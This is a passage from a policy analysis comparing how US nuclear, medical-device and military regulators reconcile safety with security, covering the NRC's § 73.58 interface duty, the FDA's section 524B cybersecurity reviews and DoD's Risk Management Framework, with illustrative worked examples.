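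Part 53 brings the two subjects closer together by making probabilistic risk assessment central to both safety classification and security planning (Campbell 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). The method systematically estimates what can go wrong and how often. It can help planners find the most important equipment and estimate what would happen if attackers destroyed it, but it doesn't give them a reliable probability of an attack.

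### The interface duty, clause by clause

The NRC's orders after September 11 did not require plants to reconcile security with safety. The agency added that duty after it had seen how plants carried out the orders, reviewed their security plans, inspected them and evaluated force-on-force exercises. New barriers, guard posts and access restrictions had changed the plants in ways that could affect how staff operated them.

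The duty also addressed part of a 2003 petition, in which the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, and a California citizens' group asked the NRC to regulate plant changes that could weaken protection against sabotage. The rule the NRC adopted also covers security changes that could harm safety.

The regulation, NRC's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (2009), has four clauses:

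- **Clause (a)** sets out who has the duty. It applies to every licensee operating a power reactor under Part 50 or Part 52, so it doesn't cover designers.
- **Clause (b)** contains the duty itself. Before changing the plant's configuration, its conditions or its security, the licensee must "assess and manage" possible harm to safety and security, including harm to the site's emergency plan.
- **Clause (c)** defines which changes count. They include planned work and work that comes up unexpectedly. Among the examples are physical modifications, new procedures, maintenance, different assignments for operators or guards, and restrictions on access.
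- **Clause (d)** covers what happens when the licensee finds a potential conflict. It must tell the appropriate people at the plant and take action to maintain both safety and security.

The timing in clause (b) matters because a conflict is much easier to fix during design than after construction. Clause (c) matters most for small changes. A new reactor control system would be reviewed anyway, but a maintenance crew might put up scaffolding beside a fence for a week without realizing that it blocks a camera or gives an intruder something to climb.

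The licensee has to satisfy both the safety and the security requirements, and the NRC can inspect how it did so. Section 73.58 doesn't rank safety above security, create a new approval or require a particular official to sign.

The NRC's Regulatory Guide (RG) 5.74, *Managing the Safety/Security Interface*, describes one way to comply that the agency's staff accept. Licensees can build the check into their existing processes for controlling changes, so that security staff review plant work that could affect them and operations staff do the same for security work. The guide isn't binding, so a licensee may comply another way.

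This arrangement is modest, and probably has to be, because a large plant makes too many changes for a regulator to reconcile each one, and it is the plant's own staff who know that a door is on the way to an important valve. But outsiders have little way of judging how well the arrangement works. They would need to know how many conflicts licensees caught in time and how many they missed, but much of the security evidence is secret.

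### A barrier in front of a valve

The figures in this example are illustrative and describe no real plant.

Suppose that attackers who cross a plant's fence need 5 minutes to reach a room containing emergency cooling equipment, while guards need 6 minutes to reach a position from which they can stop them. The attackers arrive a minute too early. The security manager proposes a steel door that would take 4 minutes to breach:

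5 + 4 = 9 minutes for the attackers, against 6 for the guards

The guards now have 3 minutes to spare, and on the security side the door is a success.

The room also contains a valve. In one accident, an operator has to open it by hand within 20 minutes of the first alarm. The control room crew needs 6 minutes to diagnose the problem and send somebody, the operator needs 5 minutes to walk there, and opening the valve takes 3 minutes:

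6 + 5 + 3 = 14 minutes, against a limit of 20

On an ordinary day the new door adds only a few seconds, because the operator opens it with a badge. But suppose that the accident also cuts power to the badge reader. The security manager has chosen a lock that stays shut without power, since otherwise an intruder could open the door by cutting a cable. The operator must wait 8 minutes for a guard to bring a key:

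14 + 8 = 22 minutes, which is 2 minutes too late

The security manager and the operations manager could each have tested the door and found nothing wrong. Somebody has to consider the door as part of the accident timeline to notice that the accident disables the badge reader.

Under § 73.58, the licensee has to do this before installing the door, because clause (c) specifically covers restrictions on access. Clause (d) then requires the licensee to tell the right people and find a solution. The plant could keep a mechanical key in the control room for the operator to take. If signing it out takes a minute, the total is 15 minutes and the door can stay. The security staff would then have to protect the key from a dishonest employee, which is a new but smaller problem.

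The delay could also weaken the security plan. Licensees may count certain operator actions as part of a target set if the operator has enough time and attackers can't interfere. Suppose the plant's defense against sabotage relies on an operator opening this valve after attackers wreck the pumps. If the door makes the operator late, the plant can't count on that action, and during an attack the guards may be too busy to bring a key.

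The security rules have an emergency provision, which the June 2026 proposal keeps. A licensee may suspend a security measure when this is immediately necessary to protect the public and no adequate alternative permitted by the license is apparent. At least a licensed reactor operator of the required grade has to approve the suspension, so the decision rests with someone responsible for the reactor. But someone still has to physically open a locked steel door, so the licensee needs to have worked out how beforehand.

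### The proposal to delete § 73.58

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, required the NRC to revise its security rules to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. The resulting proposal covers far more than the interface duty, including drug testing and the protection of spent fuel. Nuclear News' *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026) describes it as replacing decades-old prescriptive requirements with a performance-based framework, in which the NRC sets the required result and the licensee chooses how to achieve it.

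The NRC's stated reasons for removing § 73.58 are to streamline its requirements and to take out detail that it considers more suitable for guidance. The replacement, § 73.55(l)(1), is a single sentence almost identical to clause (b).

| Clause of § 73.58 | What happens to it in the proposal |
|---|---|
| (a) Applies to operating power reactor licensees | The duty moves into § 73.55, from which some plants could be largely exempt |
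| (b) Assess and manage harmful effects before a change | Stays, almost word for word |
| (c) List of the changes that count | Disappears from the rule |
| (d) Tell the right people and take action | Disappears from the rule |

Deleting the whole section would remove less than it seems to, because a licensee could hardly "manage" a conflict without telling someone about it and acting on it. Other parts of the proposed § 73.55 would also require licensees to coordinate security plans with other plans at the site and to audit their interface activities.

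But the missing clauses could matter to an inspector. Today an inspector who finds that nobody assessed the scaffolding beside the fence can cite clause (c), which mentions maintenance. Under the replacement, the inspector would have to argue that the scaffolding changed the plant's "configuration" or "conditions". Guidance could say so, but licensees don't have to follow it. NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026), the package the agency posted with the proposal, contains 13 drafts and RG 5.74 isn't among them, although the proposal refers to 15.

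Moving the duty could also create a gap for some new reactors. Under the proposal, a licensee would be exempt from the rest of § 73.55 if it could show that no attacker within the design basis threat could cause a release above a set dose, even without guards or operators to respond. The cybersecurity rule would still apply to such a plant, but the interface duty would be inside the section from which the plant was exempt. The plant would have less physical security to get in the operators' way, but a password control or network restriction could still interfere with safety equipment, so the NRC would do better to keep the duty outside § 73.55.

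In another respect, the proposal would extend the idea behind § 73.58 to the design stage. Applicants under Parts 50 and 52 would have to consider safety and security together and, where possible, solve security problems through the design itself. A designer who did so might put the valve on the other side of the steel door. The current duty starts only when a plant operates, after the walls and pipes are in place.

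The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save $561 million over 30 years at a 7 percent discount rate, or $1.01 billion at 3 percent. Nearly all the savings would go to the industry. These totals also cover changes to drug testing and guard training, so they don't show how much deleting § 73.58 would save. That saving is probably small, since licensees would still have to make the assessment.

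UCS objects to the proposal as a whole. UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) doesn't mention § 73.58, even though the group's own petition helped bring that section about. Edwin Lyman, UCS's director of nuclear power safety, says the proposal's aim is "simply to save reactor owners money" by letting them cut spending on security.

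One of the group's main complaints is about how much damage guards must prevent. Current rules require plants to protect against significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. The proposal would replace this requirement with a limit, taken from the safety rules, on the radiation dose to people outside the plant. UCS says plants could then meet the rules without being able to stop some attacks that would release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

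The dose figures support UCS on this point. The safety rules use a reference dose of 25 rem for a person at the site boundary over two hours. The NRC has put the largest possible dose at the boundary from Three Mile Island at less than 100 millirem, which is less than 1/250 of the reference dose. The NRC answers that existing plants could comply by continuing to prevent core damage, and that it needs a broader measure because some new reactors don't have a conventional core. That is a good reason to write a new measure for new designs, but a weaker reason to offer it to existing plants.

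A common measure would make the two sets of rules easier to reconcile, because safety engineers and security planners would both judge consequences by radiation dose. Aviation's security standards similarly borrow their severity scale from safety. The dispute is over where to set the dose limit when the cause is deliberate.

UCS also objects that plants could rely on the local police instead of their own armed guards. The proposal would remove the current minimum of ten armed responders, although a plant would need the NRC's approval before relying entirely on outside forces. Guards would also hold two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each would have to take part in a force-on-force exercise once every three years instead of annually. The NRC argues that training programs are mature enough for this, and plants would still hold at least one full exercise a year. But exercises provided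 some of the insights behind the 2009 rule, and holding fewer exercises would give guards fewer chances to find out that a door or a procedure gets in somebody's way.

The NRC does not appear to have finalized its security proposal. Comments were due by July 27, 2026, but the agency extended the deadline in a notice released on July 17, *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). In October it finalized a different rule, on reusing data from government reactor projects. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the NRC called that rule "the first major change to NRC reactor regulations" following the executive order, which suggests that the security proposal was still pending. If so, § 73.58 remains in force.

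### Keeping the safeguards committee out of physical security

Despite its name, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a group of safety experts. Congress established it in 1957 to give the NRC's predecessor independent advice on the hazards of reactors. The NRC's (2024) notice renewing the committee's charter lists members' expertise in reactor operations, risk assessment, accident analysis, plant design, materials science and several kinds of engineering, but not in security.

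In November 2026 the NRC published a rule (91 FR 73647, as cited in Gayed 2026, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*) that limits the committee to the reviews the NRC considers legally required. According to The Vanguard USA, the NRC states in the notice that the committee's reviews don't cover matters unrelated or merely tangential to a facility's safety, such as threat assessment, physical security and force-on-force assessments. The rule is due to take effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by December 17, 2026.

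Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reproduces the NRC's explanation that the committee should concentrate on new and safety-significant issues where its expertise is most useful. This is reasonable for threat assessment, because a materials scientist has no special insight into how many attackers to expect.

It is harder to defend for physical security as a whole. In the example of the steel door, the committee could ask whether an operator can open the valve within 20 minutes, but the door would fall under physical security. Someone would need the committee's experience of reactor operations to spot the conflict. The view that physical security is tangential to safety is also hard to reconcile with the NRC's own June proposal, which would have designers consider safety and security together.

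The practical effect may be limited, because the NRC can still ask the committee for a particular review. The Vanguard USA doesn't list cybersecurity among the exclusions, so the committee may still be able to examine what a corrupted control system could do to a reactor. But the committee would no longer be responsible for looking for conflicts between safety and physical security, and the licensee and the NRC's staff would have to find them without that independent check.

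UCS says the NRC also recently eliminated its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which it had created after September 11. The public contacts for the 2009 rule included a member of that office, while those for the 2026 proposal come from the offices for reactors and nuclear materials. Bringing security staff into the safety offices could make conflicts easier to notice, but it could also leave security with less influence, as UCS fears.

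### International advice and the British model

In 2010, a year before the Fukushima accident, the International Nuclear Safety Group, which advises the head of the IAEA, published INSAG-24, *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants*. The report starts from the shared aim of safety and security, which is to protect people and the environment from radiation, and notes that both rely on several layers of protection. It also warns that a measure taken for one can harm the other, as when barriers that slow down intruders also slow down the people responding to an accident.

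INSAG-24 has no legal force, but it covers more ground than § 73.58. The US duty begins when an operating plant plans a change, whereas INSAG-24 also deals with design and with how governments organize regulation. It accepts that a country may have one regulator or several, as long as they coordinate. It also recognizes that the operator has the main responsibility for safety, while the state must take a larger part in security because it assesses the threat. This difference supports keeping some separation between the two.

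In the United Kingdom, one regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), applies two sets of principles. Its inspectors use the Safety Assessment Principles to judge an operator's safety case, the structured argument that a plant is acceptably safe, and the Security Assessment Principles to judge the operator's security plan. The legal requirements for safety come mainly from conditions attached to the site license under a 1965 act, while those for security come from 2003 regulations that require an approved security plan.

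ONR introduced the security principles in 2017 to replace a more prescriptive approach. British operators now have more freedom to decide how to achieve a required security outcome, but they have to justify their choices to ONR, which must approve their security plans. The NRC is moving in the same direction, but under its proposal existing licensees could make many of the changes before the agency checks them through inspection.

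## The case for treating security as part of safety: medical devices

British and American nuclear operators each answer to one regulator but follow separate rules for safety and security. The FDA mainly uses one set of rules for both, and it reviews a medical device's security in the same application as its battery and alarms.

### Why the FDA counts security as safety

Medical devices can reach the US market by several routes. In the most common, the 510(k), the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The riskiest devices, such as implanted defibrillators, need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

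In its February 2026 guidance, the FDA applies this standard to security. It states that without adequate security controls across the medical device system, "there is no reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". The system includes whatever the device connects to, such as a hospital network or the server that sends software updates. An attacker who compromises any of these may be able to change what the device does. Ransomware that locks a scanner can also harm patients by delaying diagnoses, even if nobody has tampered with their treatment.

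The FDA asks manufacturers to treat exploitation of known vulnerabilities as a reasonably foreseeable failure. This idea of safety is broader than functional safety, which assumes no attacker.

The best argument for a single decision is that the FDA weighs a device's risks against its benefits to patients. A defibrillator might have a wireless link that lets doctors notice a dangerous heart rhythm while the patient is at home, but that also gives an attacker a way in. An official who judged only security would have good reason to reject the link, even if removing it would cause more deaths than any plausible attack. The FDA can consider both effects and ask for a better-protected link.

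### From advice to law

The FDA issued its first final guidance on security in device applications in 2014 and added guidance on devices already in use in 2016. Neither was binding. A 2018 report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, *FDA Should Further Integrate Its Review of Cybersecurity Into the Premarket Review*, examined how the early system worked, based on interviews and 22 applications that had succeeded in 2016. Reviewers often had to ask applicants for more security information, but they almost always accepted the answer. The checklist for screening out incomplete applications didn't mention cybersecurity, and the template that guided reviewers had no specific questions about it. The FDA had fixed both by February 2020.

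The law also used to require FDA reviewers to tie each security concern to safety or effectiveness. Chris Reed, a cybersecurity policy director at the device manufacturer Medtronic, said at a 2025 conference that this was often hard to do (Craven, 2025, *MedCon*). A reviewer who found outdated encryption, for instance, had to explain how it could hurt a patient or stop the device from working.

Congress changed this in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section has covered applications since March 29, 2023. To give manufacturers time to adjust, FDA (2023) announced that until October 1 of that year it generally wouldn't refuse to accept an application solely because the newly required information was missing.

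A new edition replaced the 2014 guidance in September 2023. The FDA's *Select Updates for the Premarket Cybersecurity Guidance* (2024) then proposed an interpretation of section 524B, and the agency included that interpretation in the June 2025 edition. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), the FDA classed the February 2026 edition as a minor revision to match its new rule on manufacturers' quality systems.

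Section 524B requires "reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure" and doesn't mention injury to patients. Reed concludes that the FDA can now reject a device for bad cybersecurity even if the device works well. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* similarly states that the law lets the FDA deny permission solely on cybersecurity grounds.

The FDA instead interprets the 2022 act to mean that assurance of cybersecurity can be part of its finding on safety and effectiveness. Under either reading, the FDA would refuse a pump that accepts commands from unauthorized people. The two readings could lead to different results for a pump that delivers every dose correctly but leaks patients' records. Before the act, the FDA would have had trouble rejecting that pump on safety grounds, but it could now argue that the pump isn't "cybersecure".

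Congress kept approval as a single decision by one agency but added a security requirement that doesn't depend on physical harm. This suggests that treating security only as part of safety had left a gap.

### Cyber devices and the duties of their makers

Section 524B applies to a "cyber device", which the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines by three features. The device includes software that its manufacturer validated, installed or authorized; it can connect to the internet; and it has technological characteristics, also validated, installed or authorized by the manufacturer, that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

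The FDA reads the second feature to cover any device that can connect by any means, even if the manufacturer didn't intend it to. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth qualify, and so does a USB port that only a repair technician uses, because somebody could connect the device through it. A pump that has never been online can therefore be a cyber device. The FDA's general security recommendations are broader and cover any device with software, even one with no connections.

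The manufacturer of a cyber device has four duties:

1. It must submit a plan to find and deal with vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale. The plan must cover coordinated disclosure, which is a procedure for receiving reports of weaknesses from outside researchers and telling users about them.
2. It must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, and it must make updates available. Known unacceptable vulnerabilities need updates on a regular, justified cycle. Critical vulnerabilities that could cause "uncontrolled risks" need them as soon as possible.
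3. It must supply a software bill of materials (SBOM), which is an inventory of the software components in the device.
4. It must meet any further cybersecurity requirements that the FDA sets by regulation.

The FDA defines an uncontrolled risk as an unacceptable residual risk of patient harm. The deadline for the most urgent updates therefore depends on how a vulnerability could harm patients, although the wider duty to keep the device secure does not. That wider duty continues after the FDA clears the device, and a manufacturer that neglects it commits a prohibited act under federal law.

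### The security file, step by step

The FDA's 2026 guidance recommends what a manufacturer's security file should contain, but manufacturers may use other methods that satisfy the law. A hypothetical infusion pump with Wi-Fi shows what each part of the file is for.

The file starts with a threat model, which sets out how someone could attack the pump and what would stop them. The FDA recommends assuming that an adversary already controls the hospital's network and can alter, block or replay messages. Checking that a command came from a nurse's workstation is then not enough, because an attacker could record a genuine command to raise a dose and send it again later. The model also covers the supply chain, maintenance and disposal, where a traditional safety assessment might miss a threat.

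The manufacturer then does a security risk assessment, scoring each threat before and after it adds protections. It has to state what score it considers acceptable and how it will transfer security risks into the safety assessment. A weakness may become easier to exploit over the pump's life, so the manufacturer should either assume the worst case or justify a milder rating for that whole period. The FDA expects manufacturers to design out any vulnerability in the US government's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities.

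The SBOM lists the pump's software, including components from other companies and open-source projects. The FDA also asks whether somebody still maintains each component and when that support will end. The manufacturer should assess any known vulnerability in a component for both safety and security. When researchers later find a flaw in widely used software, the manufacturer can search its SBOMs to see which of its devices contain that software.

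The architecture views come next. These are diagrams with explanatory text, and the FDA recommends at least four kinds. One shows the whole system, and another is the multi-patient harm view. A third traces the path of a software update from the manufacturer's server to the pump, including any hospital equipment that the manufacturer doesn't control. The rest show particular uses, such as programming a dose or sounding an alarm, in which a security failure could affect treatment.

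Testing has to show that the protections work. Testers check each security requirement and each defense in the threat model. They send the pump malformed messages to see how it reacts, and they try to break in. The manufacturer should tell the FDA how independent the testers were from the designers. If it hired an outside firm, it should submit the firm's original report, and it should explain any finding it decided not to fix.

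The last part is the plan for handling vulnerabilities found after sale. It sets out who is responsible, where they will look for reports of them and how quickly they can deliver a patch. The FDA also recommends measuring how long the manufacturer takes to fix a vulnerability and how long the fix takes to reach devices in use.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers give hospitals much of this information, including the SBOM, a list of the device's network ports and instructions for configuring it securely. Nuclear regulators keep comparable details secret. The difference makes sense because a nuclear operator defends its own plant, while a device manufacturer sells to thousands of hospitals that must defend the device themselves.

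The size of the file depends on the risk. A simple thermometer with no connections needs few security controls. A thermometer needs much more work if it connects to other devices or feeds readings to a machine that automatically adjusts treatment.

### Two analyses behind one decision

Manufacturers usually manage safety risk under ISO 14971, an international standard that defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. They identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They keep checking those judgments after the device goes on sale.

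The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation publishes the security counterparts. Its standard SW96 applies the framework of ISO 14971 to security risks over a device's whole life. Its technical report TIR57 covers how the security and safety processes should feed into each other.

| | Safety risk management | Security risk management |
|---|---|---|
| Main documents | ISO 14971 | SW96 and TIR57 |
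| Starting point | Hazards, including faults and foreseeable misuse | Threats and the vulnerabilities they could use |
| Scored alongside severity | Probability of harm | Exploitability |
| Harm considered | Injury, damage to property or the environment, and delayed or denied care | Direct or indirect harm to patients, and harms outside the FDA's remit, such as damage to a company's reputation |

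The FDA keeps the processes distinct because they consider different harms and score risk differently. Suppose that the imaginary pump restarts whenever it receives a certain malformed message, and that each restart stops the drug for 40 seconds. In normal use, such a message arrives by accident once in 100,000 hours, or 360 million seconds:

40 ÷ 360,000,000 = about 1 second of interruption in every 9 million

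A safety engineer could reasonably accept a 40-second pause for most drugs, but a security engineer would ask who can send the message that causes it. If anyone on the hospital's network can send it without a password, an attacker could repeat it every 40 seconds and keep the pump off indefinitely. That makes harm more likely and also more severe, because a patient who can tolerate a 40-second pause may not survive an hour without the drug.

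When nobody can estimate the probability of a harm, the manufacturer under ISO 14971 lists the possible consequences and works from those. A manufacturer could therefore include attacks in its ordinary safety analysis without inventing a probability. The stronger reason for a separate process is that it makes somebody look for attacks. An engineer who starts from a list of hazards and failure rates has little reason to consider what happens if a normally rare message arrives 90 times an hour.

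The two teams then have to combine their results. For example, if the security team makes the pump ignore any message without a valid digital credential, the safety team should ask what happens if the credential expires overnight. The pump needs to keep delivering the drug, and a nurse must still be able to change the dose on its keypad. An attacker could also use the keypad, so the security team has to consider who can reach it.

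The FDA recommends this kind of exchange so that a control for one type of risk doesn't create a risk of the other type. The manufacturer does most of the reconciling, much as a nuclear licensee does under its interface duty. But the FDA can see both analyses before the device goes on sale, whereas a US nuclear plant can make many changes without the NRC's advance approval.

### How a weak security file delays or sinks an application

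An application with poor cybersecurity documentation can run into problems at three stages, the first of which is an initial screening. Since October 2023, nearly all 510(k) applicants have had to use an electronic form, and the FDA puts an application on hold if the form's cybersecurity section lacks accurate answers or the relevant attachments, according to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

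The second stage is the full review, which Naomi Schwartz of Medcrypt, a company that sells security services to device manufacturers, describes in *FDA is issuing deficiency letters* (2024). The reviewer records in a template whether each expected item is present and adequate. If it isn't, the template produces a standard request for more information, which the reviewer adapts to the device. For a major gap, the FDA sends a deficiency letter and stops the review until the manufacturer replies. A 510(k) applicant has up to 180 days to reply (Medcrypt, *Navigating the 2026 FDA Cybersecurity Landscape*, 2026), so a missing test can delay a product by half a year.

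Refusing a device on security grounds is the FDA's last step. In one FDA example, alarm software for a central nursing station lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly discovered threat. The agency would first ask for more evidence. If that evidence was inadequate, it would probably find the software "not substantially equivalent" to its predicate, because nurses rely on accurate alarms to monitor patients. In a 510(k), that finding keeps the product off the market.

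The example shows that matching the predicate's security may not be enough, because a protection that was adequate when the FDA cleared the older device may since have become inadequate. It also shows that when the FDA refuses a device over security, it still explains the refusal by the security problem's effect on patients, even though section 524B may no longer require it to.

The FDA doesn't appear to publish how often any of this happens. Schwartz writes that "a large proportion" of manufacturers received deficiency letters in 2023, but she gives no figure, and the letters could concern any part of an application. Blue Goat Cyber, another security vendor, has analyzed more than 30 letters that raised cybersecurity issues, but all came from its own engagements, and it warns that its percentages aren't rates across all applications. The company also claims to have supported more than 275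 applications with no cybersecurity rejections. That claim is advertising, but it is consistent with the inspector general's finding that manufacturers usually passed review after supplying more information.

Delay is therefore probably much more common than refusal, and many delays seem to come from poor paperwork. Axel Wirth, Medcrypt's chief security strategist, said at the conference Craven covered that the most common problem was inconsistent documents, such as a threat model that didn't match the architecture diagrams, followed by outdated technology, including old encryption methods. A device with inconsistent documents may still be secure, but if the threat model leaves out a connection that appears in the diagrams, nobody may have considered how to defend it.

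Manufacturers can also face penalties after a device is on the market. The law firm Morgan Lewis describes a settlement between the Justice Department and Illumina, which makes genetic sequencing machines. A whistleblower had alleged that Illumina ignored vulnerabilities in its products and so misled the federal agencies that paid for the products. The case relied on the FDA's older quality rules, and Morgan Lewis expects section 524B to make similar cases easier to bring.

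### The European version

The European Union also puts device security inside its safety law. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, sets general safety and performance requirements for every device. Under these requirements, manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, taking information security into account. They must also set minimum requirements for the hardware, networks and security measures that the software needs to run as intended, including protection against unauthorized access.

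MDCG 2019-16 explains how to meet these requirements. It is nonbinding guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of experts from the member states. Like the FDA, the group describes safety and security risk management as linked processes. A security risk that could affect safety should go into the safety assessment, and a safety measure that could affect security should go into the security assessment.

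The United States and Europe differ mainly in who makes the decision. In the United States, the FDA reviews the application itself. In Europe, the reviewer is usually a notified body, an organization designated by a member state to assess devices, and the manufacturer can choose which one to use. Manufacturers of most devices in the lowest risk class declare their own compliance. Security expertise is therefore spread across dozens of organizations, and a low-risk device may reach hospitals without outside review of its security.

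The United States has a similar gap. Section 524B applies to manufacturers that submit an application, and many low-risk devices don't need one. The FDA's recommendations also cover these devices, but they aren't binding. The gap matters because, as the FDA points out, an attacker may be able to use a seemingly low-risk device to reach more dangerous ones on the same network.

European law is also less specific than US law. The Medical Device Regulation doesn't mention an SBOM, which US law requires for every cyber device. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires one for most products with digital elements but exempts devices that the medical regulation covers. European legislators thus left device security with the safety regulators even when they wrote a general security law.

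### Objections and replies

One objection is that a safety agency may not have enough security experts. Wirth advised manufacturers to be ready to challenge the FDA's findings, because some reviewers might not be cybersecurity experts. He added that a reviewer's checklist might miss what is particular about a device. A reviewer without security expertise could demand a useless document or accept a polished file for a vulnerable device. Manufacturers will complain about useless demands but have no reason to report a review that was too lenient.

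The FDA can reply that templates make reviews more consistent, and that manufacturers can meet its staff before applying. Reed said he had yet to see the agency ask for anything unreasonable. Separate approvals wouldn't solve the shortage, since a separate security office would need the same experts. But such an office might recruit and keep them more easily, and it would make clear who was responsible for the security judgment.

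Another objection is that security files burden small companies more than large ones. Reed's praise is weak evidence against this because Medtronic is one of the world's largest device manufacturers. Much of the cost of a security file doesn't depend on sales. For illustration, a $200,000 file would add $2 to the cost of each device for a company that sold 100,000 and $400 for one that sold 500. A small company may also need outside testers because its few engineers designed the whole device.

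The FDA's main answer is to scale the required work to the risk. A device with a single USB port will probably need only one diagram for each of the first three architecture views. Manufacturers can reuse existing documents and submit less for a change unlikely to affect security, such as a new sterilization method. This helps companies with simple products, but not a small company with a complicated one. That is hard to avoid, because an attack on a small company's pump can hurt a patient as badly as an attack on a large company's.

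The most serious objection is that section 524B leaves out most older devices. It doesn't apply to applications submitted before March 29, 2023, and hospitals may use a device for many years. The law covers an older device only if its manufacturer makes a change that needs a new FDA review.

This can discourage companies from improving older devices. Suppose a company wants to improve the alarm on an old monitor whose operating system no longer receives security updates. If the new alarm needs FDA review, the company may also have to show that the whole monitor is cybersecure, which could mean redesigning it, so leaving the alarm alone would be cheaper. Morgan Lewis notes that the statute makes no exception for such legacy devices and that the FDA offered no leniency in its 2025 guidance and didn't explain how they could comply.

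In a provision recorded with section 524B in the U.S. Code, Congress preserved the FDA's authority to ensure that devices are safe and effective, including the cybersecurity of devices the agency cleared or approved before December 29, 2022. The FDA has issued public warnings about vulnerable pacemakers and patient monitors already in use. For these older devices, though, the agency is in largely the same position as before 2022 and has to connect a security weakness to safety or effectiveness.

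The FDA's decision also covers the device rather than the hospital that connects it. The agency calls cybersecurity a shared responsibility and lets manufacturers transfer some risk to users if the users know about the risk and can manage it. A hospital still has to decide whether to let a cleared device onto its network, and US military hospitals do this through a formal security authorization.

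## The case for two approvals by two officials: equipment on military networks

A US military hospital that buys an FDA-cleared infusion pump can't connect it to the network until an authorizing official accepts the security risk. Neither the FDA nor the official takes part in the other's decision. Military aircraft similarly need both a finding that they can fly safely and a security authorization. These separate approvals are the closest precedent for approving AI systems in government.

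### The Risk Management Framework in seven steps

The Department of Defense (DoD) authorizes systems through the Risk Management Framework (RMF), which it took from NIST. DoD (2022) sets out the current version in Instruction 8510.01. The steps are:

1. **Prepare.** The organization assigns roles and decides how much risk it will tolerate.
2. **Categorize.** The system's owner rates how much harm would follow if someone stole its data, altered it or made the system unavailable.
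3. **Select.** The owner chooses security controls from a NIST catalog, with more controls for higher ratings.
4. **Implement.** Engineers put the controls in place.
5. **Assess.** An assessor checks whether the controls work and records the weaknesses.
6. **Authorize.** The authorizing official reviews the results, along with a plan for fixing known weaknesses, and decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. The official can sign an authorization to operate, attach conditions to it or refuse.
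7. **Monitor.** The owner keeps checking the controls for as long as the system runs.

Patient safety enters this process mainly at the second step, as a possible consequence of a security failure. If an attacker could change a pump's dose, the pump gets a high rating and more controls. But a pump with a design error that makes it miscalculate doses could pass all seven steps, because none of them tests the calculation.

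The head of the military service or agency appoints the authorizing official, who must be a government employee with expertise in the technology. No system may operate without a current authorization. Under the instruction, the RMF informs the department's buying and testing processes but doesn't replace them, so a signature at step 6 isn't meant to show that equipment is safe or works as intended.

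### What changed in September 2025

In September 2025 the department, under its new name, the Department of War, announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The department criticized the RMF for relying on static checklists and manual work, and promised continuous, automated monitoring. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that the construct "replaces" the RMF.

The department's own chart, the DoD chief information officer's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, suggests a smaller change. It fits the seven RMF steps into five phases. The first three steps belong to Design, and the other four belong to Build, Test, Onboard and Operations, in that order. Authorization falls under Onboard, so it still comes before full operation. A request to vendors from the military health system, reposted by Govly, uses the department's new name and still lists RMF requirements.

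A system that feeds live security data to the monitoring staff can hold a continuous authorization instead of one that expires on a fixed date. If the data later show a high risk, a watch officer can decide to disconnect the system.

That power makes sense for an office server but could be dangerous for a patient monitor, because disconnecting it may stop nurses from seeing an alarm. The design team on the chart includes the mission owner, the system owner, engineers and cybersecurity staff, but no one responsible for safety. Someone in that role could work out in advance which systems a watch officer shouldn't disconnect without warning.

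### A cleared pump at a military hospital

The Defense Health Agency (DHA) runs the US military's hospitals and clinics. Its 2020 procedure for medical equipment, *Cybersecurity Logistics (CyberLOG) Medical Devices and Equipment (MDE) Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, requires a cybersecurity assessment and approval for every device. The procedure doesn't mention FDA clearance.

Suppose a military hospital wants to buy the Wi-Fi pump. Before the hospital awards a contract, it supplies preliminary vulnerability scans and the manufacturer fills in a risk analysis. The scanner logs in to the pump, so it can find weaknesses invisible from outside. CyberLOG, the agency's device security office, then has 10 working days to make a recommendation.

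If the agency has already authorized the same make, model and version, CyberLOG adds the hospital to the list of approved locations within another 10 working days. If not, CyberLOG starts the RMF process, endorses the finished package and sends it to the agency's cybersecurity division, and the authorizing official decides.

A first authorization takes far longer. GovForum's *DHA RFI* reproduces a notice to industry, apparently from fiscal year 2022, in which the agency said the process took "12-months or more" and was "plagued by backlogs". A year has about 250 working days, so the first hospital to want a pump could wait about 25 times as long as the second.

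The agency was considering a way to move that wait ahead of the purchase. Outside firms would, for a fee, help manufacturers get a device approved before any military hospital wanted it, but the government wouldn't promise to buy it. That would suit a company with a popular scanner better than a small company that might sell the military only three machines.

After the second approval, hospital staff must still contact CyberLOG before changing the pump's configuration, and review its security controls every quarter. They may scan the pump only when no patient is using it. *Army Medical Device Cyber Team Balances Benefits and Risks of Technology* (Crown, 2018) explains that a scan or software update could shut down a device during treatment, and that a security patch tested on ordinary computers could make it malfunction. The people running the security program have to catch the safety hazards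 that security measures create.

### The same pump at a veterans' hospital

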